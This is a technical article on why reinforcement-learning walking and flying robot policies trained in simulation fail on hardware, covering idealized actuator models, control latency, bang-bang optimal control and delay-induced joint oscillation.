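# Idealized Actuator Models, Control Latency and Bang-Bang Exploits in Simulated Robots

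## What a simulator assumes about a motor and what a real joint does

Engineers now train many walking robots in simulation, using reinforcement learning. A computer runs a virtual copy of the robot, gives each moment a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. The controller, called the policy, is usually a small neural network that maps sensor readings to joint commands. Engineers use simulation because learning by trial and error involves more falls than a real robot can survive. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained the quadruped ANYmal on nine days of simulated walking, which took four hours on a desktop computer. When a trained policy works on the real robot without further training, this is called zero-shot transfer.

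Policies trained in simulation often fail on real robots, and the motors are a common reason. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) trained three walking policies for a 53 kg ANYmal with identical rewards. Two were trained in a simulator that included a model of the joint motors, and the third with only the robot's description file, which lists its links, masses and joints. When commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s, the real robot settled at about 0.85 m/s under the two policies trained with motor models. Under the third, it lost its gait within about three seconds and a safety crane caught it, though that policy could still turn the robot on the spot. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that a gait that worked in a simulator with no motor model and no delay made the real Minitaur, a small quadruped, fall immediately.

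Motors account for only part of the gap between simulated and real robots. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes failed transfer mainly to actuator dynamics and communication delays, but also to poor models of ground contact.

### One command, from the policy to the joint and back

An actuator, in the sense that matters here, is everything between a joint command and the torque on the joint: electronics, firmware, motor, gearbox and any spring. On the ANYmal of 2019 the walking policy ran 200 times a second. Every 5 ms the onboard computer evaluated the network, which took about 25 microseconds, and obtained twelve target angles, one per joint. It sent them over a communication link to the electronics at the joints. There a PD (proportional-derivative) controller turned each target into a torque:

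τ = Kp (q* − q) − Kd q̇

Here q* is the target angle, q the measured angle and q̇ the joint speed. Kp acts like the stiffness of a spring pulling the joint towards the target, and Kd like a damper. Hwangbo and colleagues set Kp to 50 N m/rad and Kd to 0.1 N m s/rad, so when a joint at rest is 0.6 rad from its target, the commanded torque is 30 N m.

With gains this low, the target angle is therefore more like a request for force than a position the joint is expected to reach, and training produces policies that set targets out of reach in order to push. If the target jumps from 0.6 rad above the joint's current angle to 0.6 rad below it, the requested torque goes from +30 to −30 N m. The formula allows a policy to do this from one step to the next.

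A second controller then works out the motor current that should produce the desired torque. A third, the field-oriented controller, converts that current into voltages on the motor's windings. The motor turns, and the gearbox reduces the speed and increases the torque. On ANYmal, the gearbox winds up a spring, and the spring's deflection puts torque on the joint. Encoders measure the deflection and the joint angle. Software calculates the joint speed from successive angles, so the speed estimate is noisy. These readings then go back to the policy.

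Other robots have the same chain at different rates. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the policy of the sprinting quadruped BlackPanther2 at 50 Hz and its motor control at 1000 Hz, so each policy command covered twenty motor updates. They also passed the joint and body readings through a 10 Hz low-pass filter. If that filter is first-order, it delays slow signals by about 16 ms, most of a policy step, before they reach the network. Minitaur's computer does not run a real-time operating system, and its control rate varies between about 150 and 200 Hz.

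Bjelonic and colleagues tested the current loop of a hip drive from Tytan, another quadruped at ETH Zurich. They measured a bandwidth of about 346 Hz, which is the highest frequency of command that the loop follows without large loss of amplitude. Up to 25 Hz, the motor torque lagged the command by no more than 5 degrees. A policy that runs at 50 Hz cannot command an oscillation faster than 25 Hz, so for such a policy this motor is nearly perfect by itself. But when they fitted a simulator to the complete robots, they got a delay of 7.5 ms for both Tytan and ANYmal. Most of that presumably comes from communication and software, since the current loop's dead time was only 0.4 ms.

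### The ideal actuator model and its omissions

The ideal actuator model replaces the chain with the PD formula alone. The joint receives whatever torque the formula gives, with no delay and unlimited bandwidth. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, describe near-ideal torque sources as the standard abstraction in robotics. The model is fast to compute, needs no measurements, and matches a good current loop over a limited band. On ANYmal, however, Hwangbo and colleagues compared its predictions with torques measured during learned locomotion and found a typical error of 5.74 N m, which is large given that the robot's learned gait used 8.23 N m on average.

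Physics engines can idealize motors even further. The position control built into Bullet, the engine behind the Minitaur simulation, chooses each torque so that the angle and speed at the *end* of the time step satisfy the PD law. A real drive can use only the measurements it has already taken. Tan and colleagues point out that, with large gains, the simulated motor can stay stable where the real one oscillates. According to the documentation of Isaac Orbit, a robot-learning framework, its built-in joint drives mimic ideal behaviour and do not truly model physical drives. Its successor, Isaac Lab, also offers a motor with speed-dependent torque limits and a PD controller with delayed commands. But the user has to set the delay, because its minimum defaults to zero in *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_pd_cfg*.

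Latency, the time from a measurement or command to the moment its effect reaches the controller or the joint, is only one of the omissions. Torque limits are another, and they depend on speed. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so less voltage remains to drive current as the speed rises. The simplest model is a straight line,

τ_max(ω) = τ_stall (1 − ω/ω₀)

with τ_stall the torque at standstill and ω₀ the speed at which no torque is left. mjlab's *Actuators*, the documentation of another simulation framework, gives an example motor with 50 N m at standstill and a top speed of 30 rad/s. At 24 rad/s the line leaves 10 N m. A simulator that only caps the torque at 50 N m would still deliver five times as much. The area under the line, or under the more complicated curve of a real motor, is the torque-speed envelope.

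Friction can be large too. Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a damping coefficient of about 5 N m s/rad to ANYmal's joints, roughly eight times the damping gain in the robot's PD controller. At 2 rad/s, a joint loses about 10 N m of torque to this damping.

The motor's rotor also adds inertia to the joint. Behind a gearbox of ratio N, the rotor turns N times for every turn of the joint, and its inertia at the joint is multiplied by N². *Booster Lab* (2026), a training pipeline for the Booster T1 humanoid, uses this rule to set what simulators call armature inertia. In mjlab's figures for one motor of the Unitree G1 humanoid, the rotor has an inertia of only 0.0000489 kg m², but with a gear ratio of 14.3 it adds about 0.01 kg m² at the joint, as much as a one-kilogram weight ten centimetres from the axis. Without this added inertia, the simulated joint starts and stops too easily.

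Real joints also bend, and their gears have play, or backlash. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that policies trained without these effects were brittle on the small humanoid BRUCE and tended to fail when it tipped backwards. All the joints also draw on one battery. Even with fitted joint models, ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but peaked near 3 m/s in reality, where the battery's 32 A limit restricted its speed.

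### Direct-drive, geared and series elastic joints

The most damaging omission depends on how the motor connects to the joint. Minitaur's eight motors drive its legs directly, so there is little friction and no gearbox to multiply the rotor's inertia. The ideal model fails on the motors' electrical behaviour instead. Tan and colleagues first modelled torque as proportional to current, but real torque levels off as the current rises, so the real robot often sank to its feet under controllers that worked in simulation. They also allowed for a battery voltage anywhere from 14.0 to 16.8 V, a difference of 20%, and for delays between the computer and the motors.

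Gears let a small motor carry a heavy robot, but they add friction, backlash and armature inertia. Tytan's hips have a gear ratio of only 5.6, which keeps these effects modest. For a highly geared robot, Kovalev and colleagues compared a policy trained on the simulator's default actuator with one trained on a motor model they had fitted to recorded motion. Over ten runs on the hardware, the policy trained on the fitted model walked 46% farther and strayed 75% less in rotation. Many users would have started from the default, so the comparison is a fair measure of how much an idealized actuator model reduces performance on such a robot.

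ANYmal's joints are series elastic actuators, in which a geared motor drives the joint through a spring. The spring protects the gears from impacts and allows torque to be measured accurately. It also makes the actuator's response time depend on the size of the torque change. To change the torque by Δτ through a spring of stiffness k, the motor has to wind the spring by an angle Δτ/k at a limited speed, so a swing from +30 to −30 N m takes at least twice as long as a rise from 0 to 30 N m. No single delay setting reproduces this, which is one reason Hwangbo and colleagues found the joints so hard to model by hand.

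### When a wrong model becomes an exploit

Every simulator models its motors inaccurately in some respect, often harmlessly. The term "actuator exploit" covers only behaviour that earns simulated reward through a motor property that the real motor lacks. Training keeps whatever raises the reward, and torque that arrives instantly or is available at any joint speed can raise it, so an exploit can arise without anyone intending it.

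In the BlackPanther2 work, Tao and colleagues trained one policy with a constant torque cap at all speeds and another with a realistic torque envelope, then ran both in a different simulator that enforced realistic limits. The realistic-envelope policy reached 12.4 m/s. The constant-cap policy reached 11.0 m/s and pitched and rolled more, because its gait relied on torque at high joint speeds that the limits clipped.

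By contrast, in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a robotic fish's swimming policy on an idealized motor and measured the real motor only after the fish had swum in a pool.

| Motor parameter | Idealized, used in training | Identified afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Position gain | 800 | 5.41 |
| Armature inertia (kg m²) | 0.001 | 0.0113 |
| Joint damping (N m s/rad) | 0 | 0.48 |
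| Torque limit (N m) | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Delay (ms) | 0 | about 14 |

Few of the simulated values are close to the real ones, yet the policy transferred without tuning. It came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed runs and 5 of 8 disturbed ones. The policy set the parameters of a rhythm generator with a capped frequency instead of commanding the motor directly, and the tail beat at about 1.3 Hz. At that frequency, 14 ms is less than 2% of a cycle, whereas at 25 Hz it would be more than a third.

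When the researchers removed the generator in simulation, training converged on a small, fast flutter of the tail, which earned as much reward as a broad stroke in their simplified water model. As they put it, "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The flutter exploited the water model rather than the motor, and they never tried it on the real fish, so we don't know whether it would have failed there.

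A robot can shake or fall for reasons other than an exploit. ANYmal's limbs shook violently after it was trained on an ideal model, probably because of unmodelled delays, but other causes can look similar. *SLIM* (2025) describes a Unitree Go1 quadruped with an arm on its back that sometimes shook hard as it came to a stop, though rarely in simulation. The developers had not modelled the motors, but most of the shaking seemed to go away when they hid the arm's commands and readings from the walking policy.

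A simple test narrows the question. Take the finished policy, change nothing in it, and run it again in simulation with a less ideal motor. One version delays each command by a few physics steps. mjlab has a wrapper for this that fits around any of its actuators; at 500 physics steps a second each step of delay is 2 ms, so four steps roughly match the 7.5 ms of ANYmal. Another version makes the torque lag behind the request:

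τ_new = τ_old + (Δt/T)(τ_requested − τ_old)

where Δt is the physics step and T the time constant of the lag. With T at 10 ms the bandwidth is about 16 Hz. Then compare the return, the total reward over a run, with its original value.

If the return drops only slightly when delay is added to the simulated motor, the policy does not need an ideal motor. If the return collapses at a delay that the real robot has, the reward depended on motor behavior that the robot lacks. The added delay has to match the hardware's, because any feedback controller fails if the delay is long enough. Running the policy with a body 10% heavier also helps, since a policy that falls under every small change is brittle in general, and its failure under delay is weak evidence about the motor. Training a second policy with the delay present from the start is even more informative. If it earns nearly the same return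 with smoother commands, the task never needed instant torque. Passing the test shows only that a policy tolerates the particular flaws the tester added.

The review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) divides remedies for the mismatch between simulated and real actuators into better simulators and more robust policies. To improve the simulator, some researchers model the motor's physics and measure its parameters, as on Minitaur and BlackPanther2, while others train a neural network on data from the real joints to predict their torque, as on ANYmal. To make the policy more robust, researchers randomize the delay and other properties during training, or penalize and filter abrupt commands so that the policy stays within what the motor can follow. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead adds a low-level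 controller that makes the real actuator behave like the simulated one, as far as its bandwidth and torque limits allow.

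## Why training favours switching between extremes

Policies trained in simulation often push their commands to the limits of the allowed range, partly because extreme commands are the best way to earn many rewards. Bang-bang control uses only the extreme values of each command and switches between them, as a thermostat does when it turns a furnace fully on or fully off. In the 1950s and 1960s, mathematicians worked out under what conditions such control is optimal. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses that theory to explain the policies that reinforcement learning produces.

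### Deriving the best action

The argument covers any system whose rate of change is linear in the action:

ṡ = f(s) + g(s) a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1

Here s is the state, which for a robot includes the joint angles and speeds. The action is a, scaled so that its limits are −1 and 1. The term f(s) is how the state would change with no action, and g(s) is the effect of one unit of action. Robots with ideal motors fit this form, because joint accelerations are linear in the joint torques. A policy that outputs target angles fits it too, because the PD formula is linear in the target. With several joints, the same reasoning applies to each action separately.

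The aim is to maximize the total of r(s) − c(a) over a run, where r(s) is the reward for being in a state and c(a) is the cost of acting. An action matters now through its cost and later through the states it leads to. To put both on one scale, control theorists introduce the costate p, a list with one number for each component of the state. Each number measures how much the future total would rise if that component were slightly larger now. The Hamiltonian then combines the immediate and future effects:

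H = r(s) − c(a) + pᵀ(f(s) + g(s) a)

According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, named after the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, the best action at each moment is one that maximizes H over the allowed range. Most of H does not contain a. What remains is

σa − c(a), with σ = pᵀg(s)

The number σ is the future reward that one unit of action buys. The best action depends on σ and on the cost:

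| Cost of the action | Best action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 if σ is positive, −1 if σ is negative | Bang-bang |
| Absolute value of a | 1 if σ is above 1, −1 if σ is below −1, 0 in between | Bang-off-bang |
| a² | σ/2, capped at −1 and 1 | Generally smooth |

With no cost, the quantity to maximize is σa, a straight line that is highest at one end of the action's range. If σ is 0.1, pushing helps only a little, but the best action is still a full push of 1. The best action is 0 with the absolute-value cost and 0.05 with the quadratic cost. If σ then drifts to −0.1, the best action jumps from 1 to −1 with no cost, but only moves from 0.05 to −0.05 with the quadratic cost.

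The size of the effort penalty matters as well as its shape. If the designer gives the quadratic penalty a weight w, the best action becomes σ/(2w). At w = 0.01, the action is at its limit whenever σ exceeds 0.02, so a reward with a small effort penalty can still produce almost pure bang-bang control.

Pontryagin's principle applies to continuous time, but a policy acts in discrete steps, so the result does not carry over exactly. Seyde and colleagues found that the steps in their benchmarks, which run at 40 to 100 Hz, were short enough for the continuous theory to be a good guide.

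### A mass moved in minimum time

Take a mass of 1 kg at rest, a force of at most 1 N in either direction, and a target 1 m away where the mass must stop. The reward is −1 for every second that passes. If x is the position and v the speed, then ẋ = v and v̇ = a, and the Hamiltonian is

H = −1 + p₁v + p₂a

The best force is 1 when p₂ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The costate equations are ṗ₁ = 0 and ṗ₂ = −p₁, so p₂ changes linearly with time. It can cross zero only once, so the best plan has at most one switch. The mass accelerates at full force for 1 second, covering 0.5 m and reaching 1 m/s, then brakes at full force for 1 second and stops at the target. The trip takes 2 seconds, the shortest time possible within the force limit.

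A smooth alternative reduces the force steadily from 1 N to −1 N and takes √6 (about 2.45) seconds, which is 22% longer. But the squared force integrated over the trip falls from 2 to about 0.82. Heating in a motor's windings grows roughly with the square of the torque, so the slower trip might be better for a real machine, but the stated reward depends only on the time taken.

Reinforcement learning comes close to the fast solution. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) trained policies on this problem from random starting positions and speeds, using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm. The policies needed 31.6 steps on average, against 30.3 for a near-perfect bang-bang controller, but used more than 90% of the available force on only about a third of the steps. Shamass then added a training term that pushed commands towards the limits. The resulting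 policies used at least 90% of the force on 99% of steps, but reached the target in only 2% of runs because they no longer switched at the right time. Using full force is easy to learn, and most of the difficulty is in timing the switch.

### Singular arcs and chattering

The principle does not determine the action when σ is zero, because H then does not depend on the action. This does not matter if σ only passes through zero, as in the minimum-time problem. A stretch of the path where σ stays at zero is called a singular arc.

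Suppose the mass has reached the target and the reward now falls with its distance from it. The best force for holding the mass still is zero, which is in the middle of the range. A controller limited to the two extremes can approximate zero force by alternating between them, and the approximation improves as it switches faster. In continuous time, it may have to switch infinitely often within a finite time. Such rapid, repeated switching is called chattering.

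In a simulation, the control rate limits how often a controller can switch. At 50 Hz, a controller that alternates between 1 N and −1 N on every step reverses the force 50 times a second, but the 1 kg mass moves back and forth by only 0.1 mm. A reward based on position would hardly change, so training would barely favour a steady zero force over this alternation. With an ideal motor, the alternation carries no other penalty.

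### Policies that can use only the extremes

Most learned controllers for continuous actions are Gaussian policies. For each command, the network outputs the average and spread of a bell curve, and the command is drawn at random from that curve and limited to the allowed range. Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian policy with a Bernoulli policy, which chooses between the minimum and maximum command by a weighted coin flip. They trained both kinds on simulated tasks from the widely used DeepMind Control Suite, including a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker, a quadruped, a dog and a humanoid.

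The experiments compared coin-flip policies with Gaussian ones using four quite different algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns only from its latest attempts, while SAC and Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO) reuse old ones. DreamerV2 learns a model of the task from camera images and practises inside it. On most tasks the coin-flip policies scored about as well as the Gaussian ones, and sometimes better. They did worse with SAC on the cart-pole tasks, where training tended to converge too early, and with DreamerV2 on a task of spinning an object with a finger. On the version of cart-pole that penalizes effort, they swung the pole up and balanced it, but kept using full force and incurring the penalty after it was upright.

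The Gaussian policies could output intermediate commands, but they mostly output extreme ones. The researchers sorted the commands from 1,000 steps of each trained MPO policy into 11 bins. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the commands were concentrated in the outermost bins. On cart-pole with an effort cost, the policy used extreme commands to swing the pole up and commands near zero to hold it there, much as the theory predicts. The humanoid's commands were more mixed, and they differed between joints and between training runs.

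The coin-flip policies could instead have scored well because a policy that always acts at full strength explores more of the task during training, which could make up for a cruder final controller. To remove the need for exploration, Seyde and colleagues trained two new policies to imitate a finished Gaussian policy. One was Gaussian and the other could use only extreme commands. They performed similarly on every task except the humanoid, where the extremes-only policy did clearly worse. Intermediate commands therefore contributed little to the original policy's score on the other tasks, but the humanoid needed them, so the result may not extend to complicated robots with many joints.

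The same group later built a simpler learner around these findings, described in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022). It estimates the value of each extreme separately for every joint. According to *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026), the learner performs competitively with SAC and another leading algorithm, TD3, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of joints.

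### Penalties on effort and their effect on exploration

Penalising effort to discourage extreme actions can stop a policy from learning the task. Seyde and colleagues tested this on versions of cart-pole, walker and quadruped that gave reward only for substantial success. Without a penalty, all the policy types could learn the cart-pole and walker tasks. With a quadratic penalty, the Gaussian policies ended with no reward on any of the three tasks, because they learned to reduce the penalty by doing very little and so never reached the reward. The policies restricted to extreme actions solved the tasks, since their penalty was the same whatever they did.

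On the ordinary walker and quadruped tasks, penalties for large commands and for abrupt changes made the Gaussian policies smoother but also lowered the quadruped's score on the original reward.

Later work eased this conflict by changing the available commands during training. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) began with two command values per joint and gradually increased the number to nine. The learner could explore with full-strength commands early on and settle on finer ones later. Raising the penalty on effort made its control noticeably smoother and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. All of these experiments were run in simulation.

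An earlier method, from *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019), sets a minimum level of task reward and minimizes effort subject to that minimum. It adjusts the balance between reward and effort automatically during training. In a humanoid standing task, average reward was 0.961, against 0.964 for a policy trained with no effort penalty, while the effort measure fell from 37.2 to 5.6. For walking, effort fell less, and the reward dropped from 0.953 to 0.869.

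### The case against the reward

On this evidence, bang-bang control is arguably the correct solution to a badly designed reward. If the reward counts only speed or progress, with no penalty for heat, noise or wear, the learner loses nothing by using full force. Six of the eight main tasks that Seyde and colleagues used had no action cost. Such a reward can waste a lot of effort. For the standing humanoid, for example, the unconstrained policy used more than six times the effort for virtually the same result.

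A better motor model would not necessarily stop training from favouring extreme commands. Suppose the torque τ follows the command u with a lag, τ̇ = (u − τ)/T. The torque becomes part of the state, but the system is still linear in u, and so is the Hamiltonian. Without an effort penalty, the best command therefore still lies at an extreme, although the lag changes when it should switch.

Experiments support this. Bohez and colleagues simulated Minitaur with a realistic motor model, a 20 ms delay and random variations in the robot's properties. With a target speed of 0.5 m/s and only a small fixed weight on the power penalty, the policy still used power inefficiently despite the realistic motor model, averaging about 0.76 m/s at a power penalty of 808 W. The constrained method averaged 0.55 m/s at 143 W.

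Saturated commands can also work very well on real machines. Origer, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, computed the best rotor commands for a small drone under a cost that they could slide from energy to time:

J = (1 − ε)T + ε∫‖u‖² dt

Here T is the flight time and u contains the four rotor commands. When only energy counted (ε = 1), the commands were smooth and an example flight took 1.65 seconds. The same flight took 1.2 seconds with bang-bang commands when only time counted (ε = 0). The model included a 30 ms rotor lag, so the switching between extremes did not depend on motors that respond instantly.

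Racing drones use the same approach. The drone described in *MonoRace* (2026) won the April 2025 autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi, beating the other AI teams and three human world champions in direct heats. Its network sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second and can change a command from zero to full throttle in 2 ms. Time is what counts in a race, so a designer has good reason to accept the wear.

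### Why the simulator still matters

Seyde and colleagues anticipated the objection that bang-bang policies would be fragile on real robots, so they tested it in simulation. They trained bang-bang and Gaussian policies with altered masses, body shapes, friction and damping. After training, they also lowered the control rate, added sensor noise, froze or blanked sensor readings for five steps at a time, and delayed all readings by six steps. At the benchmarks' control rates, six steps are 60 to 150 ms, far more than the 7.5 ms measured on ANYmal. The bang-bang policies lost about as much of their score as the Gaussian ones.

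But the Gaussian policies had mostly converged to extremes, so the test largely compared one bang-bang controller with another. The comparison with policies trained to be smoother is more informative, and those were only slightly more robust. This supports bang-bang control, but only to a limited extent, because every test took place in simulation. The researchers degraded the sensors and changed the body, but they did not simulate heat, wear, gear play or springs in the motors. They also scored the results with the same kind of reward, so a robot that walked well would lose nothing for overheating a motor.

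They suggest that bang-bang control worked because a heavy body responds slowly to force and so smooths out sudden changes. The amount of smoothing depends on what the command controls. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde and colleagues also trained a simulated Sawyer robot arm whose commands set speeds instead of accelerations. Speed commands are smoothed less before they affect the motion, and control with only two values worked poorly until the learner had finer commands available. On a real robot, parts between the motor and the body can also respond much faster than the body itself, so the gears may be under strain even when the torso is steady.

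A plan is optimal only for the model used to compute it. In a simulated landing from 5 m by Origer and colleagues, a plan based on a top rotor speed of 12,000 rpm switches to braking 0.1 seconds later than one based on 10,000 rpm. If the true limit is 10,000 rpm, the drone that brakes later hits the ground. A smoother plan leaves some thrust in reserve to correct such a mistake. When the objective weighted time and energy equally, the real drone kept flying with an assumed limit that was 1,000 rpm too high, though it strayed well off its path at the start. The purely time-optimal networks were hard to keep stable even in a disturbance-free simulation that matched their training model.

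*End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the advantage remains on hardware. It compared a network trained to command the four motors directly with one trained to request thrust and rotation rates from a conventional controller, which kept some motor power in reserve.

| Average time for six laps | Simulation | Real drone |
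|---|---|---|
| Direct motor commands | 15.75 s | 17.35 s |
| Through a conventional controller | 17.14 s | 17.40 s |

Direct control was 1.39 seconds faster in simulation but only 0.05 seconds faster in reality. The network had learned behaviour that its reward favoured, but most of its advantage depended on the simulation. Although the simulator already included a motor lag and corrections learned from flight data, the real motor speeds still differed from the modelled ones, which the researchers give as a possible reason for the lost advantage.

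### Extremes that come from the learning algorithm

Recent experiments suggest that a policy which uses extremes often hasn't found the best solution to its reward, although both sides of this dispute tend to assume it has. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began with a simulated pair of legs driven by 80 muscles. After training with PPO, 89% of the muscle commands were within 5% of a limit. They first suspected the muscle model, which smooths each command before it produces force, but removing the smoothing only lowered the figure to 87%.

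They identified the cause as the entropy bonus, a part of the training objective that rewards randomness so that the policy keeps exploring. PPO programs often measure this randomness before squeezing the command into its allowed range. The bonus then widens the spread of commands and does not stop their average from drifting past a limit. He and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in this bonus. The share of commands near a limit was 71% with the usual bonus, 30% with no bonus, and 19% with randomness measured after the squeezing. The version with the usual bonus also earned the lowest reward.

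The researchers repeated the comparison on a simulated dog that had to stand up. With the usual bonus, commands jumped from one extreme to the other 4.7 times per second, and the average return was about 470. When randomness was measured after the squeezing instead, commands jumped less than 0.1 times per second, and the return was about 594. Random draws were not the main reason for the jumping, since the usual version still jumped 2.3 times per second when the researchers used only the average command. They trained three policies per version, so the exact returns are uncertain. Still, the policies that switched constantly earned less than the steadier ones, so they can't be the best policies for this reward.

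Other training methods differ just as much. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods for training a humanoid to move through the same maze. The first produced commands beyond 95% of the limit 0.7% of the time, and the second did so 92.3% of the time. In the hardest maze for a four-legged "ant", the first method used extremes more often than the second, so neither is consistently smoother.

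Extreme commands are therefore weak evidence of an actuator exploit. They can be optimal under a reward that ignores effort, or a side effect of the learning algorithm, and both can happen without an ideal motor. In other cases the simulator is at fault, as with the ANYmal policy trained without a motor model, which had the same reward as the two policies that walked. A designer who sees saturated commands has reason to check the effort penalty and the entropy bonus as well as the motor model. If only the reward were fixed, the policy would still time its switches for the wrong motor, while a better motor model would still leave the policy without a penalty for using full force.

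## How delay and limited bandwidth cause shaking, heat and wear

With latency, a controller reacts to where the joint was a moment ago, so it keeps pushing after the joint has reached its target and drives it too far. A simulation with instant feedback doesn't produce this delay-induced overshoot, so training can produce a policy that is stable only without delay. Tan and colleagues call latency one of the main causes of instability in feedback control, and report that policies trained without it often begin to oscillate on the real robot and then fail.

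### A switching controller that reacts 20 ms late

Suppose a controller always moves a joint towards its target at 10 rad/s and reverses when the sensor shows that the joint has passed it, but each reversal takes effect 20 ms late. The joint overshoots the target by 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) before it reverses. It takes 20 ms to return to the target, then overshoots by 0.2 rad on the other side. The joint keeps swinging this way, and each full cycle takes four delays, or 80 ms, which is 12.5 cycles per second.

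Without the delay, only the simulation's time step limits how quickly the controller reverses. At 500 steps a second, the joint travels at most 0.02 rad past the target before it turns back, and a smaller time step reduces this overshoot. On a plot of the robot's motion, the overshoot would look like slight noise.

*Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2019) proves a general version of this result. For short delays, the size of the swing is proportional to the delay, and the period is

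period = (2 + v₁/v₂ + v₂/v₁) × delay

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds in the two directions. Equal speeds give the factor of four. If gravity slows the joint to 5 rad/s on the way up, the period rises to 90 ms.

A motor usually sets a force rather than a speed, which changes how the shaking depends on delay. With some friction in the joint, the swing is still proportional to the delay, but the period grows only with the square root of the delay. Cutting the delay to a quarter therefore makes the swing a quarter as large and the shaking twice as fast, so better electronics can reduce a visible wobble to a buzz without eliminating it.

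Such oscillations persist because nearby motions settle into them. *Dynamics of a time-delayed relay system* (Illing, Ryan and Amann, 2023) reports that simple switching loops with a delay converge to one slow, stable oscillation under mild conditions. In a more complicated loop, where the switch responds to speed, the paper finds that many stable oscillations can coexist, and the starting conditions determine which one appears. In principle, the same machine could shake at different frequencies after different pushes.

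Real gears behave the same way. *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018) describes an experiment on a geared test rig with a switching controller set to reverse at speeds of ±0.1 rad/s. Delay in the control system caused it to reverse at ±0.2 rad/s instead, and the rig settled into a steady oscillation of roughly 200 cycles per second.

### How much delay a PD controller tolerates

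Most robots have a PD controller at each joint, which reduces its push as the joint nears the target. Take a joint with an inertia J of 0.1 kg m² and no friction. Without delay, any positive gains Kp and Kd bring it to rest. With a delay T, whether it comes to rest depends on what happens to an oscillation as it passes once around the loop, from joint to sensor to controller and back. Control engineers describe this with the open-loop response:

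L(s) = e^(−sT) (Kp + Kd s) / (J s²)

Here s stands for jω, where ω is the frequency of the oscillation in radians per second and j is the square root of −1. Slow oscillations come back larger than they started, and fast ones come back smaller. At the crossover frequency they come back the same size:

J²ω⁴ = Kp² + Kd²ω²

At that frequency, the oscillation dies out if the returning torque opposes it, but continues forever or grows if the torque arrives late enough to reinforce it. The phase margin is the extra lateness the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle. Without delay, it equals arctan(Kd ω/Kp). Dividing this value by 360 and multiplying by the length of a cycle gives the delay margin, the longest delay before the joint becomes unstable.

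| | Kp = 60, Kd = 2 | Kp = 250, Kd = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover frequency | 4.6 Hz | 16.4 Hz |
| Phase margin without delay | 44° | 76° |
| Delay margin | 26.5 ms | 12.9 ms |
| Delay margin if only the damping term is late | 43 ms | 13 ms |
| Delay margin if only the stiffness term is late | 37 ms | 55 ms |
| Delay margin with a 10 ms torque lag added | 17 ms | 7.3 ms |

In an ideal simulation, the stiffer controller reaches the target sooner than the softer one, without overshooting or ringing, and has a larger phase margin. But its crossover frequency is 3.6 times higher, so each millisecond of delay reduces its phase margin 3.6 times as much. With a 20 ms delay, the softer joint still comes to rest, although slowly. The stiffer joint's oscillations grow until the motor reaches its torque limits and switches between them, much like the bang-bang controller above.

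Joints start to oscillate at delays well below the delay margin. *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers* (Zhao, Paine and colleagues, 2015) reports that several simulated actuators oscillated once the phase margin dropped below about 50 degrees. The stiffer joint reaches that phase margin at a delay of only 4.5 ms.

Zhao and colleagues also delayed the controller's two terms separately. Delaying the damping term did far more harm than delaying the stiffness term, so they recommend computing damping in the electronics at the joint and only stiffness on a slower central computer. The stiffer joint in the table fits their finding, but the softer joint doesn't, because their analysis assumes gains that prevent overshoot and the softer joint has too little damping to prevent it.

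More damping therefore does not reliably stop shaking. With Kp at 60, raising Kd from 2 to 3.5 increases the delay margin from 26.5 to 30 ms, but raising it to 10 reduces the margin to 15 ms. Joint friction acts without any delay, so real joints with a lot of friction, such as ANYmal's, can tolerate more delay than these frictionless examples.

### What a torque lag does to fast commands

Limited bandwidth has a related effect. Suppose the torque approaches the command gradually, with a time constant T of 10 ms. An oscillating command of frequency ω then produces a torque that is smaller by a factor of 1/√(1 + ω²T²) and late by arctan(ωT):

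| Frequency of the command | Torque that remains | Lateness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 99% | 7° |
| 12.5 Hz | 79% | 38° |
| 25 Hz | 54% | 58° |
| 100 Hz | 16% | 81° |

The 10 ms lag barely changes an ordinary walking movement but takes away much of the strength of rapid corrections. A policy running at 50 Hz might balance a simulated robot with full-strength pushes that each last one 20 ms step. An ideal motor delivers the whole effect of each push within that step. With the lag, a push that starts from zero torque delivers 57% of its effect during the step and the rest afterwards, when the policy may already be commanding the opposite push. If the policy acts every 2 ms, only 9% of the effect arrives within the step.

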